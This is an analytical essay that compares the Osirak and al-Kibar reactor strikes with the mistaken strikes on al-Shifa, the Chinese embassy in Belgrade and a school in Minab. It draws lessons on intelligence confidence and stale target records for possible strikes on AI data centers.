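A reactor makes plutonium when uranium-238, the common form of uranium, absorbs spare neutrons from the chain reaction. To use that plutonium in a bomb, engineers must remove the irradiated uranium and chemically separate the plutonium, a step called reprocessing. Some reactors are much better at making plutonium than others because their other materials absorb fewer neutrons.

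According to Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Iraq asked France for a gas-graphite reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France instead agreed in 1975 to supply a 70-megawatt Osiris-type research reactor and a small companion, together known as Osirak. The large reactor's core sat in a pool of ordinary water, which leaves few spare neutrons for making plutonium. Its fuel was 93 percent uranium-235, so it contained little uranium-238 to convert into plutonium. To make much plutonium, Iraq would have had to put extra uranium into the core, wrap more around it as a "blanket", and then reprocess it. Italy had sold Iraq "hot cells", shielded rooms for handling radioactive material, that might have been used for reprocessing.

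Governments disagreed widely about how much plutonium the reactor could produce. Reiter collected their estimates, and the last column below shows five kilograms, his figure for the most sophisticated small bomb, divided by each estimate. Iraq's first design might have needed more.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1983 | about 1 kg | 5 years |
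| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | about 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | about 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | about 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |

The Congressional Research Service was the most skeptical. Shortly after the raid, it estimated that Iraq would most likely have needed 10 to 30 years to make enough material for one warhead, even if it evaded every inspection.

Much of the disagreement was about whether Iraq could cheat undetected. The CIA calculated that a uranium blanket could raise output from 1 kilogram a year to 10, which is more than Israel's estimate, so Israel's figure was physically possible. But the CIA "strongly" believed that Iraq could hardly build the blanket without the French or the IAEA noticing.

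### Whether Iraq could have cheated

Iraq had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), promising not to build nuclear weapons and accepting IAEA inspections, known as safeguards. Its contract with France added more protection. French technicians were to work at the reactor until 1989 and file daily reports, and IAEA inspectors were to visit every two to four weeks. France also agreed to withhold fuel if it saw signs of misuse, as Bennett Ramberg, a former State Department official, explains in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*.

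Reiter calculates that secretly making one bomb's worth of plutonium would have taken about 1,200 movements of radioactive uranium rods, each a meter long and weighing up to 20 kilograms, in and out of the pool. Operators would also have had to shut the reactor down at the right times, rearrange the core to hide the missing rods and falsify the records. Producing the extra neutrons would have used up fuel faster than research did, and France, which supplied the fuel, would have seen the difference in Iraq's orders.

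Skeptics could cite some real incidents. After Iranian aircraft bombed the nuclear complex in 1980, Iraq kept IAEA inspectors out for months, saying the site was unsafe. In January 1981 it imposed a wartime blackout, which would have made surveillance cameras useless. Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, told a congressional committee that the agency had not arranged for any cameras. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed throughout 1980 and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. As for the cameras, the agency had not yet written the detailed inspection rules, because the reactor was not yet running.

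I find the safeguards argument convincing for slow, hidden diversion.

It is weaker against a government willing to break its promises openly, because France had already delivered about 12 kilograms of weapons-grade fuel in 1980. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash program to turn safeguarded fuel into a bomb, but ran out of time. The raid that destroyed Osirak nine years earlier had left the fuel intact.

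France had also developed a fuel called Caramel, enriched to only about 7 percent and useless as bomb material. Iraq at first refused it. Reiter thinks France might have insisted on Caramel anyway, because François Mitterrand, who became president in May 1981, wanted tighter controls on nuclear exports. By December 1981 France had decided to supply only Caramel, but nobody has shown whether the raid influenced that decision.

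### What Israel believed

Israel had good reason to suspect Saddam Hussein's intentions. In September 1975 Saddam publicly called the French purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". Ramberg notes that he repeatedly told aides between 1978 and 1981 that Iraq needed the bomb to confront Israel. In *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb*, Brands and Palkki (2011) used records captured after the 2003 invasion and concluded that he hoped a bomb would cancel out Israel's own and let him start a bloody conventional war. Israel also knew how a state could disguise a weapons reactor, because it had disguised its own at Dimona.

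If Israel made a mistake, it was in linking Saddam's ambition for a nuclear weapon to this particular reactor. Braut-Hegghammer concludes in a policy brief that Iraq meant to use Osirak to acquire know-how, which it could later apply in a larger reactor that inspectors did not monitor. Reiter instead describes plans to make plutonium in Osirak itself, and an order from Saddam in December 1979 to build a weapon in defiance of the NPT, though the evidence for the order is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, a disputed witness. Both accounts could be partly true, since Saddam may have expected a bomb from a reactor that his scientists knew was unsuitable. Mahdi Obeidi, one of those scientists, recalled "a mismatch between idea and reality".

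Before bombing Osirak, Israel asked France to cancel the sale of the reactor and leaked alarming stories to the press. In April 1979 its agents blew up reactor parts awaiting shipment in southern France, and they may have killed several people working on the program. When Prime Minister Menachem Begin proposed a raid to his security cabinet on October 14, 1980, the deputy prime minister, Yigael Yadin, and the chief of military intelligence, Yehoshua Saguy, were among those who doubted that Iraq could build a bomb. Begin prevailed, and he defended the raid afterward by claiming that "another Holocaust would have happened" (quoted in Berenji, 2025, *Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability*).

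Begin wanted to strike before the reactor began operating, so that bombs would not scatter radioactive material. This gave him a deadline long before Iraq could have had any plutonium. Richard Wilson, a Harvard physicist who inspected the ruins in December 1982, disputed the claim that bombing a working reactor would have spread fallout over Baghdad. If Wilson was right, Israel had more time than Begin thought.

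Israel may also have lacked some reassuring information. The American ambassador, Samuel Lewis, warned Begin in December 1980 against "precipitate action" and told him Washington was pressing France and Italy to reconsider their nuclear aid. But it is unclear whether anyone told the Israelis about secret French measures to prevent an Iraqi weapons program, according to a National Security Archive account republished by Shafaq News as *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981*.

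### Resolution 487

On June 19, 1981, the UN Security Council voted 15 to 0 to condemn the raid, with the United States in favor. *Resolution 487 (1981)* called the attack a "clear violation" of the UN Charter, which forbids states to use force against one another's territory or independence, and a serious threat to the whole IAEA safeguards system. It urged Israel to open its own nuclear sites to the agency and declared that Iraq was entitled to compensation, but it imposed no sanctions.

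The Council relied on the IAEA's testimony that it had applied safeguards in Iraq satisfactorily "to date". That testimony was evidence about nuclear material and had no bearing on what Saddam intended to do later. Begin had strong evidence about Saddam's intentions but poor evidence that Saddam could achieve them with this reactor.

American officials decided to condemn Israel but, as Secretary of State Alexander Haig put it, "draw the line on punishment". They held up a delivery of F-16 fighters, the type Israel had used in the raid, while lawyers considered whether Israel had broken the terms of sale. Within about a week the national security adviser, Richard Allen, was advising President Ronald Reagan to treat the matter as political rather than legal. The Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor* attributes the softening partly to the embarrassing discovery that the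 previous administration had received clear signs, unknown to the new one, that Israel meant to strike.

### Did the raid delay an Iraqi bomb?

For years most commentators assumed the raid had worked. Dick Cheney, the defense secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the pilots for making the war easier. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said the raid had delayed Iraq's nuclear program by up to 15 years. Ephraim Kam, of Tel Aviv University's Jaffee Center, thought Iraq would otherwise probably have had a bomb before it invaded Kuwait, Israel National News reported. Amos Yadlin, who flew on the mission and later ran Israeli military intelligence, wrote in June 2025 that it had "eliminated Saddam Hussein's nuclear ambitions". The Libertarian Institute's *Lessons Unlearned from Israel's Bombing of Iraq's Osirak Reactor* (2025) disputes that claim.

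Yadlin's claim is wrong, because Saddam's program expanded after 1981. Saddam released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention and told him Iraq needed a deterrent against Israel. In September 1981 Iraq set up a secret weapons program with its own staff and budget, according to an article by Braut-Hegghammer quoted in Media Matters' *WSJ Distorts Osirak Strike Outcome To Justify Pre-Emptive Strike* (2011). Jafar persuaded Saddam to remain in the NPT so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak had been destroyed while the new work went on elsewhere. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise factories, to hide their heat from reconnaissance, and to build walls that would blow away in a blast and leave the frame standing.

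Jeremy Tamsett, whom Reiter treats as the raid's best defender, makes a more careful case that it delayed an Iraqi bomb. He says that destroying the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, a route with supply and engineering problems that Iraq never solved. Iraq had no bomb by 1991, and without the raid it might have spent the same resources on secret plutonium reactors.

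Reiter disputes this at several points. Tamsett assumes that Osirak could have made 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, about three times Israel's estimate. The enrichment program made progress. By August 1990 Iraq had a working centrifuge and plans for 1,000 more, and Jafar expected enough uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, estimated that Iraq could have had enough for two bombs by 1995 and for three more each year from 1997. Iraq did start designing a secret plutonium reactor in 1985, but only after France declined to rebuild Osirak, and it never got beyond theoretical studies. By 1991 Iraqi scientists had not yet worked out how to build the explosive parts of a weapon, which they would have needed with either plutonium or uranium.

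Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, agrees with Reiter. In *The Osirak fallacy*, he finds no evidence that the raid delayed Iraq's nuclear program and thinks it may have sped the program up. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, draws a more mixed conclusion from Iraqi sources. She argues that the raid set off a covert weapons program that had not existed before, but also pushed Iraq onto a harder and slower technical path. She describes the effort before 1981 as "directionless and disorganized". A decade later, despite great inefficiency, Iraq was nearly able to make a bomb.

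The dispute is about what Saddam would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone. Reiter has a good case that Osirak would not have given him a bomb by 1991, so the raid probably prevented little by that date. The claim that the raid accelerated the program is harder to prove. Saddam already wanted a bomb and was at war with Iran, and once Osirak was running, he would soon have learned how little plutonium he could get under inspection. He might then have started a secret program anyway. Reiter concedes the possibility but thinks it would have come later. Iraqi scientists who worked on the reactor are also imperfect witnesses, because they have some reason to describe it as harmless.

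The best-known evidence that the raid accelerated Iraq's nuclear program comes from Reiter, who writes that the program grew afterward from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Others have repeated these figures, including Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, in a passage reproduced in RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012). Reiter's sources are Jafar's memoir and a 2003 television interview with Hamza. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamal, who had defected, called Hamza a "professional liar", and Albright, who had written an article with Hamza, concluded that he had begun to exaggerate. Two former American officials, Richard Perle and James Woolsey, defended Hamza.

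Reiter also gives no dates for the figures and does not say whether the dollar amounts are annual or cumulative. If they are cumulative, a program would look much larger after ten years even if it had never accelerated. Elsewhere in the article he says staff and budget grew about 15-fold, but his own numbers imply more than 17-fold for staff and 25-fold for money. Jafar's release and the separate organization are still good evidence of growth because they do not depend on these figures, but the exact size of the growth is not known.

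The raid also made Iraq harder to monitor. The State Department's intelligence branch warned at the time that it might have done more harm than good, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021). Braut-Hegghammer argues that such attacks can give outsiders a false sense of security while the work moves underground. American agencies failed to find Iraq's hidden program before the Gulf War, and their embarrassment over missing it contributed to the 2002 overestimate. A strike on a correctly identified site helped cause a false negative and, indirectly, a false positive two decades later.

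### A reactor with nothing to show outside

France built Osirak openly under contract, so nobody had to work out what it was. Syria kept its building at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates, secret. On April 24, 2008, American officials explained to reporters how they had identified it (*Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor*, 2008).

From 2001 the agencies received information that North Korean nuclear organizations were dealing with senior Syrians, and they later dated the contacts to about 1997. By 2003 they judged from the participants that the dealings were probably nuclear, but they did not know where any work was taking place. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project in the Dayr az Zawr region. Analysts searched satellite images of the area and found a large, unidentified building in a remote canyon.

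American agencies could not tell from satellite images what the building at al-Kibar was. Reactors normally need massive electrical equipment, ventilation and cooling, and none of these were visible from outside. The building stood in a canyon behind an earthen mound. Syria hid the reactor hall's outline, which resembled that of North Korea's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon, with thin outer walls and a false roof. It piped cooling water up the canyon from the river to an underground tank. Construction began in about 2001, and American agencies did not identify the building as a reactor for roughly six years.

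In the spring of 2007 the agencies acquired dozens of photographs taken by hand, inside and outside the building, over time. The officials would not say who took them or how the agencies obtained them. To confirm that the photographs showed the right building, analysts compared its doors, windows and holes in the walls with those in overhead images. They could start from a crawlspace in an interior picture, follow it to a wall and a ventilation duct, and then find that duct coming out of the matching window in an overhead image. Some of the photographs were taken before Syria added the outer walls and showed the shape that those walls later concealed.

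The interior photographs also showed a steel-lined concrete vessel and, in the floor above it, a pattern of vertical tubes for control rods and fuel. That pattern belongs to a gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor, and it closely matched the one at Yongbyon. According to the officials, only North Korea had built reactors of this kind in the previous 35 years. A reporter pointed out that the design, an old British one called Calder Hall, had long been public, so Syria might have copied it without help. The objection challenged the claim of North Korean help, but not the identification of the building as a reactor.

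Israel's attack produced further evidence. The bombs wrecked the building, and Syria's demolition of the remains on October 10 briefly exposed heavily reinforced concrete structures where the photographs had led analysts to expect them. Syria then buried the site and put up a new building over it.

### Four judgments at different levels of confidence

The officials told reporters that they had given President Bush four conclusions. They attached a confidence level to each:

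| Judgment | Confidence at the time of the strike |
|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High |
| North Korea and Syria had cooperated on nuclear matters for about a decade | High |
| North Koreans were helping to build this reactor | Medium, higher after the strike |
| The reactor's purpose was to make fuel for nuclear weapons | Low |

The agencies had low confidence in the last judgment because they had found almost none of the other parts of a weapons program. The region had no reprocessing plant, which Syria would have needed to extract plutonium from spent fuel. One of the officials agreed with a reporter that the reactor "makes no sense" without that step. The officials also could not say where Syria would get its uranium fuel. Crail's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* reports that Syria had done some work on extracting uranium and on hot cells, but mostly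 in small projects with the IAEA's help.

The officials nevertheless believed, by a process of elimination, that the reactor was for weapons. No power lines or switching equipment led from the site, so it could not supply electricity. It was less suitable for research than facilities Syria already had. Analysts considered whether the building might be an oil-fired power plant, an irrigation works or a water-treatment plant, but found none of the tanks, turbines or pipes that these would need. They also considered and rejected the idea that North Korea had put the reactor in Syria for its own use. That left plutonium production for Syria, and they could think of no reason other than a weapon for a government to accept the expense and political risk.

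One official insisted that low confidence described how much evidence the agencies had, not whether they were "more or less sure", and that on this point they were relying mostly on reasoning. This fits the distinction between confidence and probability that American rules now require analysts to make. Reporters were still confused, and one asked whether the Americans had told Israel that they had low confidence in the weapons judgment.

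An argument by elimination depends on considering every plausible alternative, and the officials did not mention one that Braut-Hegghammer later gave for Osirak, that a government might build a reactor to gain experience for a later one. Even so, a secret, undeclared plutonium reactor bought from North Korea is much stronger evidence of military purpose than a supervised French research reactor. The weapons judgment was probably right, but no one outside Syria has been able to confirm it.

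In its *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008), the White House also said that Syria's cover-up after the strike had reinforced its confidence that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes. The intelligence officials said that the cover-up certainly did not weaken the case, but they kept their confidence level at low. They had good reason to, because Syria was obliged to declare any reactor to the IAEA and so had a motive to bury an undeclared one whatever its purpose. The cover-up was strong evidence that Syria had something illegal to hide, but weaker evidence of a weapon.

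The officials were highly confident that the reactor was close to operating, but they based this mainly on what they could see from outside. When Syria finished the pipeline and pump house in early August 2007, no visible work remained, and the officials felt they had to assume that Syria could start the reactor at any time. They also expected weeks or months of testing, and Crail adds that without a known source of fuel the starting date was unclear. Outsiders watching a data center would have the same difficulty, because once the power and cooling were connected, they could not see how soon the owner would begin a training run.

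### Why Bush refused and Israel struck

Bush and the Israeli government drew opposite conclusions from largely the same intelligence. In his 2010 memoir, *Decision Points*, Bush recalls that Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked him to bomb the reactor. He refused because his agencies could not tell him with confidence that it was part of a weapons program, and he did not think he could justify attacking a sovereign country without that confidence. He had already gone to war in Iraq over weapons that did not exist. The officials at the briefing said his administration had instead considered combining diplomacy with threats of force to get the reactor dismantled before it operated.

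Israel regarded a Syrian nuclear capability as a threat to its existence and was unwilling to wait. Its aircraft destroyed the building in September, before Syria had loaded any fuel. The officials said Israel had neither asked for nor received a "green light" from Washington. They said the United States had shared intelligence with Israel but had not supplied targeting information. No one in either government seriously disputed that the building was a reactor. The governments differed over how much evidence of the reactor's purpose they needed and how much harm they expected from waiting.

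Both governments then kept quiet. The Americans feared that disclosing the facts would put Syria under great pressure to retaliate, so they waited seven months, until they thought the danger had receded. Syria also had reason to stay quiet, because complaining loudly about the loss of an undeclared reactor would have invited inspectors. President Bashar al-Assad eventually described the site as a military one under construction. Syria did not retaliate. The secrecy probably helped, though Syria was also much weaker than Israel and might have held back anyway.

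The secrecy limited outside scrutiny. Only 22 members of Congress received briefings in the fall of 2007, and the Washington Times (2008) reported complaints from both parties when the rest learned of the matter on the day it became public. The IAEA asked governments for information in October 2007 but received none, and it could not reach a conclusion from satellite images. When the Americans finally shared their evidence, Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's director, criticized them for withholding it and Israel for bombing first. The delay made retaliation less likely, but it also gave Syria time to clear the site, which destroyed much of the independent evidence.

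Inspectors visited in June 2008 and found particles of processed uranium, which Syria attributed to Israeli munitions. In May 2011 the IAEA reported that the building had "very likely" been a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared, and the following month its governing board referred Syria to the Security Council. The agency's report supported the American judgment that the building was a reactor, but it made no finding that the reactor was for weapons.

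Unlike Iraq, Syria is not known to have rebuilt. Ramberg suggests that an attack can end a nuclear effort if the country lacks the scientists to start again, and Syria had depended on North Korea. In a policy brief, Braut-Hegghammer similarly hypothesizes that a strike may discourage a country at an early stage, have mixed effects on one further along, and drive a country that has mastered the whole process toward a bomb. By this reasoning, a strike on an advanced AI developer would probably have little lasting effect. Its engineers would survive, and it could keep copies of its software and models elsewhere, although replacing tens of thousands of chips might take many months.

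### What evidence from inside a site can settle

At al-Kibar, the decisive evidence of the building's function came from photographs taken inside it. They showed a floor full of control-rod and refueling tubes above a steel-lined vessel, which hardly anything except a reactor has. Photographs from inside a suspected AI facility could be almost as useful for identifying its function. They could show whether a hall contained AI chips or ordinary servers, and the cabling might show whether the chips were connected to work together on a single large job.

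The methods used at al-Kibar would help much less in determining the purpose of an AI facility. Analysts there could rule out a power station because the site had no power lines, and could rule out other uses in the same way. AI chips are general-purpose, so a hall full of them would let analysts rule out few uses. They would have to look for the steps that would follow from a military purpose, much as the Americans looked for a reprocessing plant. Those might include contracts with an army, officers working with the developers, or tests of the model with weapons or command systems. Most of the evidence for these steps would be in documents and conversations, away from the building that a government was thinking of bombing.

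## Strikes on sites mistaken for something else: al-Shifa, Belgrade and Minab

Israel knew that Osirak and al-Kibar were reactors when it bombed them. In three well-known cases, the United States hit a building that it had misidentified, or whose suspected use nobody ever confirmed. The buildings were a medicine factory in Sudan in 1998, the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and an elementary school in southern Iran in 2026.

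### Al-Shifa: one soil sample

On August 7, 1998, al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people. Thirteen days later the United States fired cruise missiles at al-Qaeda camps in Afghanistan and at the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. The missiles destroyed the factory and killed a night watchman. Clinton administration officials said that the plant was involved in making the nerve agent VX and had links to Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader, who had lived in Sudan until 1996.

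The chemical evidence was a single soil sample. An agent working for the CIA collected it in December 1997, reportedly about 60 feet from the factory's entrance, and a laboratory found that it contained EMPTA, a compound used in making VX. The CIA vouched for the sample's chain of custody, but the US government did not release the laboratory data and opposed Sudan's request for a UN investigation of the site.

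Michael Barletta's *Chemical Weapons in the Sudan* (1998) reviews the public evidence. Officials had said that EMPTA had no commercial use, but the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons thought it might have some. Chemists also suggested that a laboratory could have mistaken a pesticide with a similar structure for EMPTA. Because the agent took the soil from outside the building, the chemical could have come from somewhere else.

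Suppose, for illustration, that a weapons plant would leave such a trace 60 percent of the time, and that an innocent chemical, contamination or a laboratory error would produce one 5 percent of the time. One positive sample then multiplies the odds by 12, raising a 2 percent suspicion to about 20 percent. A second positive sample, collected by someone else and tested elsewhere, would raise it to about 75 percent. If the same agent had collected both, the second would have added much less, because the agent's mistakes or dishonesty could have affected both.

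The officials knew little else about the factory. They said at first they had no evidence that it sold medicines, but it did, and the UN had approved a contract for it to send veterinary drugs to Iraq. They learned only after the strike that its owner was Salah Idris, a Sudanese-born businessman living in Saudi Arabia. Idris had bought the plant in March 1998, three months after the agent took the soil, so even a perfect sample would have been evidence only about the plant under its previous owner.

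Idris hired investigators and a chemist, Thomas Tullius of Boston University, who tested material from the site and found neither EMPTA nor the substance it breaks down into. Idris paid for the work, and samples from October 1998 can't prove what was in the ground ten months earlier. Still, a plant that handled EMPTA regularly would probably have left some residue. The Treasury had frozen about $24 million of Idris's money and released it in May 1999 rather than defend the freeze in court. Idris also sued over the strike itself, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that the decision to attack was a political question that judges could not review, so no court ever weighed the evidence.

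Some officials had doubts beforehand. According to *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004), a National Security Council aide told Sandy Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, nine days before the strike that the government would need much better intelligence on the plant. Berger worried more about sparing the factory, and asked what the administration would say if terrorists then released nerve gas in the New York subway. Years later, Clinton, Berger and the CIA's director, George Tenet, told the commission that they had been right, and pointed to the soil sample. The commission noted that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment.

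The strike on al-Shifa has not been proven a mistake, though the site was most likely only a medicine factory. Accounts at the time said it made about half of Sudan's medicines, or more, including drugs for malaria and tuberculosis. Werner Daum, the German ambassador in Khartoum at the time of the strike, wrote in 2001 that several tens of thousands of deaths seemed a "reasonable guess" at the toll from losing the factory. Sudan did lose a source of medicine, but nobody has counted the resulting deaths, and the number depends on how far the country managed to import replacements.

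### The embassy in Belgrade

On May 7, 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and wounding more than 20 people. The CIA had proposed the target, believing the building was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement. The directorate was a real military target, and its headquarters stood roughly 300 meters away.

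Tenet explained the mistake to a congressional committee that July. CIA officers had the directorate's correct street address but no map that showed the building. They estimated its position from the numbering on parallel streets, a method soldiers learn for finding their way on the ground. It assumes that numbers advance at the same rate on neighboring streets, which is too unreliable for aiming a bomb. The precision weapons hit the point the CIA had supplied.

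The military checks proposed targets against databases of embassies, hospitals and other protected places, and that check should have caught the mistake. China had moved its embassy across Belgrade in 1996, but the databases still had the old address, even though American diplomats had visited the new building. One intelligence officer suspected that the target was wrong and telephoned colleagues, but failed to stop the mission. The New York Times (2026) reports that military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and quotes Tenet as saying that database maintenance had suffered because his work force was "spread thin". The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers in 2000.

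An American envoy presented this explanation in Beijing in June 1999. The Chinese government called it unconvincing, partly because it could not accept that a country with such advanced intelligence had failed to find an embassy. In October a British and a Danish newspaper reported that NATO had bombed the embassy deliberately because it was relaying Yugoslav military signals. American and British officials denied this, and an investigation by The New York Times in 2000 found no evidence that the attack was intentional. The outdated address and the crude method explain the error well enough, but much of the evidence for them came from the government that had dropped the bombs, so Chinese officials had some reason to discount it.

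Crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China for days, and Beijing suspended military contacts and talks on arms control and human rights. The United States paid $4.5 million to the victims and their families and agreed to pay $28 million for the embassy. Relations recovered within about a year. A government that bombed the wrong data center might likewise not be believed when it called the strike a mistake, because the owner's government would judge the attacker's motives as well as its competence.

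### The school at Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town near the Strait of Hormuz. The bombing of Tehran had begun that morning, and teachers were phoning parents to collect their children. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike that killed* (2026) describes the school strike as the deadliest reported strike of the war.

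The building had once belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps Navy, which American forces were attacking that day. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times show that Iran fenced it off between 2013 and 2016, took down watchtowers, opened three public entrances, marked out a sports field and painted the walls blue and pink. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) dates the wall separating it from the base to 2015, while an NBC report relayed in Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* dates the separation to about 15 years earlier. By all three accounts, the change was at least ten years old. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

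Estimates of the toll differ. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm, spent months checking public information and identified 157 of the dead by name: 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults. It puts the total between 157 and 168. Iranian state media reported around 150 deaths by the next day and 168 soon afterward. Some reports treat 168 as the total, while others treat it as the number of children and add 14 adults. By March 11 American newspapers were citing Iranian sources for a toll of at least 175. In a July letter, 25 American senators cited at least 175 dead, including about 120 children, according to *Gillibrand urges release of Iran school strike report after reported delay* (2026). The Airwars count is the best supported because it identifies the dead by name, whereas Iran cut off the internet, published no list of the dead and used the number 168 as a slogan.

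### How the old record survived

The DIA keeps a database of thousands of possible targets, each with a number and an agency responsible for updating its entry. In March, The New York Times reported preliminary findings that the DIA's entry still labeled the school as military and that officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, used that entry to create the strike coordinates. It is less clear what they thought the building contained. One person told the Washington Post that the record identified it as a factory. Another mentioned an arms depot in the same area and did not know whether officials had confused the two.

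At least one analyst noticed the change and in 2019 recorded it in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Analysts reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody corrected the entry. In July, Senator Tim Kaine of Virginia wrote to the Pentagon that the military had kept revalidating the school as a target, and asked what procedure exists for reviewing a target after an analyst raises a concern (Kaine 2026). If that account is right, each review made matters worse by giving the outdated entry a newer date.

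The target database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. A former DIA analyst said in a television documentary that staff were supposed to recheck developed targets every three to five years, but that some records went far longer without review. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) treats this testimony as important but unproven. The Pentagon also keeps lists of protected sites such as schools and hospitals. Wes Bryant, a former official in the office that was updating the lists, told the Associated Press that they were known to be out of date and that the updating stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office.

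CNN reported in July, in an account repeated in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), that alerts in the target-development software told commanders to verify old intelligence again and that senior officers bypassed the alerts for "expediency". This is the most serious of the allegations, and it comes from three anonymous sources. It implies that some commanders knew the records were old, but not that anyone in the chain of command knew this building was a school.

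### What the investigations have concluded

An initial US military inquiry quickly found that American forces were likely responsible for the Minab school strike. Reuters had reported this finding by March 5, according to Stewart and Ali (2026) in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. The missile was a Tomahawk, which no other country in the war uses. President Donald Trump nevertheless blamed Iran in the first days, and in June he still said, "I don't think it was us". He was giving a wrong account of who carried out the attack while his own military had evidence against it.

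The Pentagon assigned a fuller investigation to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted a report in April. Central Command then held it for review. In July, CNN's Zachary Cohen reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that leaders had also not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. One official replied that the investigation was meant to replace that review. By mid-October the Pentagon had published nothing, and senators were protesting a report that publication would wait until after the November elections. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran has opened its own inquiry, according to Middle East Eye. Leaks, satellite images and several news organizations provide good support for the stale record, but there is no official answer on who should have caught it.

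### What the targeting software did

The American military used AI in the campaign. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI tools were sifting data for his officers and that humans made every final decision to fire. The main system, Palantir's Maven, combines satellite images, intercepted signals and other intelligence into one picture of the battlefield. A Pentagon official says in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that it also matches targets with the units best placed to hit them. People familiar with the operation told the Washington Post that Maven, working with Anthropic's language model Claude, suggested and ranked targets and issued coordinates. The Decoder reported that the system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

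Nobody has shown publicly that the software picked the school. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was an unlikely cause, and Albergotti's sources, many of them former military officers, said the base would have been on a list compiled by people over decades. Both accounts date from the first weeks, and some of the sources had an interest in defending the new systems. The Washington Post's sources did not know whether the school was among hundreds of locations added shortly before the war.

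The dates support the officials on one point. The building changed use by 2016 and the analyst's note went astray in 2019, so the label was wrong years before anyone used a language model for targeting. Woodcock and Dorsey make a different criticism, that AI pushed bad records into strikes faster than people could check them. *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis in Just Security, raises the possibility that Maven gave an old entry a false appearance of confidence. That is plausible, since the United States had hit 5,500 targets within two weeks, but commanders in a hurry could have skipped the checks without any AI. Settling this would require Maven's logs for this target, which could show whether the system displayed the record's age and whether anyone looked. Better-connected software might also have prevented the strike by comparing the entry with an ordinary online map.

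### Which of these errors could happen to a data center

| Site | What the attacker relied on | What would probably have exposed the error |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Shifa | One soil sample, taken under a previous owner | A second, independent sample and a check of who owned the plant |
| Belgrade | A position worked out from street numbers | A current list of embassies |
| Minab | A database entry at least ten years out of date | A recent satellite image or an internet search |

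A mistake like Belgrade's seems least likely for a very large AI site, which is visible from space and usually well publicized. It is more plausible for a modest data center in a business park with many similar windowless buildings, or for one hall on a campus where several companies operate.

The error at al-Shifa could recur wherever a government has one striking piece of evidence, such as an informant's report or a power reading, and no independent way to test it. A decision to attack a suspected AI facility would probably go to a head of government, as the al-Shifa decision did. Attention at that level might well catch an outdated address. At al-Shifa, it did not make up for the lack of a second sample, and secrecy excluded some of the people who could have asked for one.

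Of these mechanisms, the outdated record best fits data centers. At Minab, the military missed the site's new use even though it was painted on the walls. A cloud company can replace an army tenant with a drug company without any change visible to satellites, so new photographs would make an old judgment look current without testing it. Rechecking every three to five years would be far too slow for tenants on contracts of a year or less, or for workloads that change within hours. An analyst would need recent contracts, customer records or a source inside the company, and would need to note when each piece of information was last known to be true. The danger would be greatest in a war, when officers work through long target lists. Iran's strikes in the Gulf showed that such lists may well include data centers.

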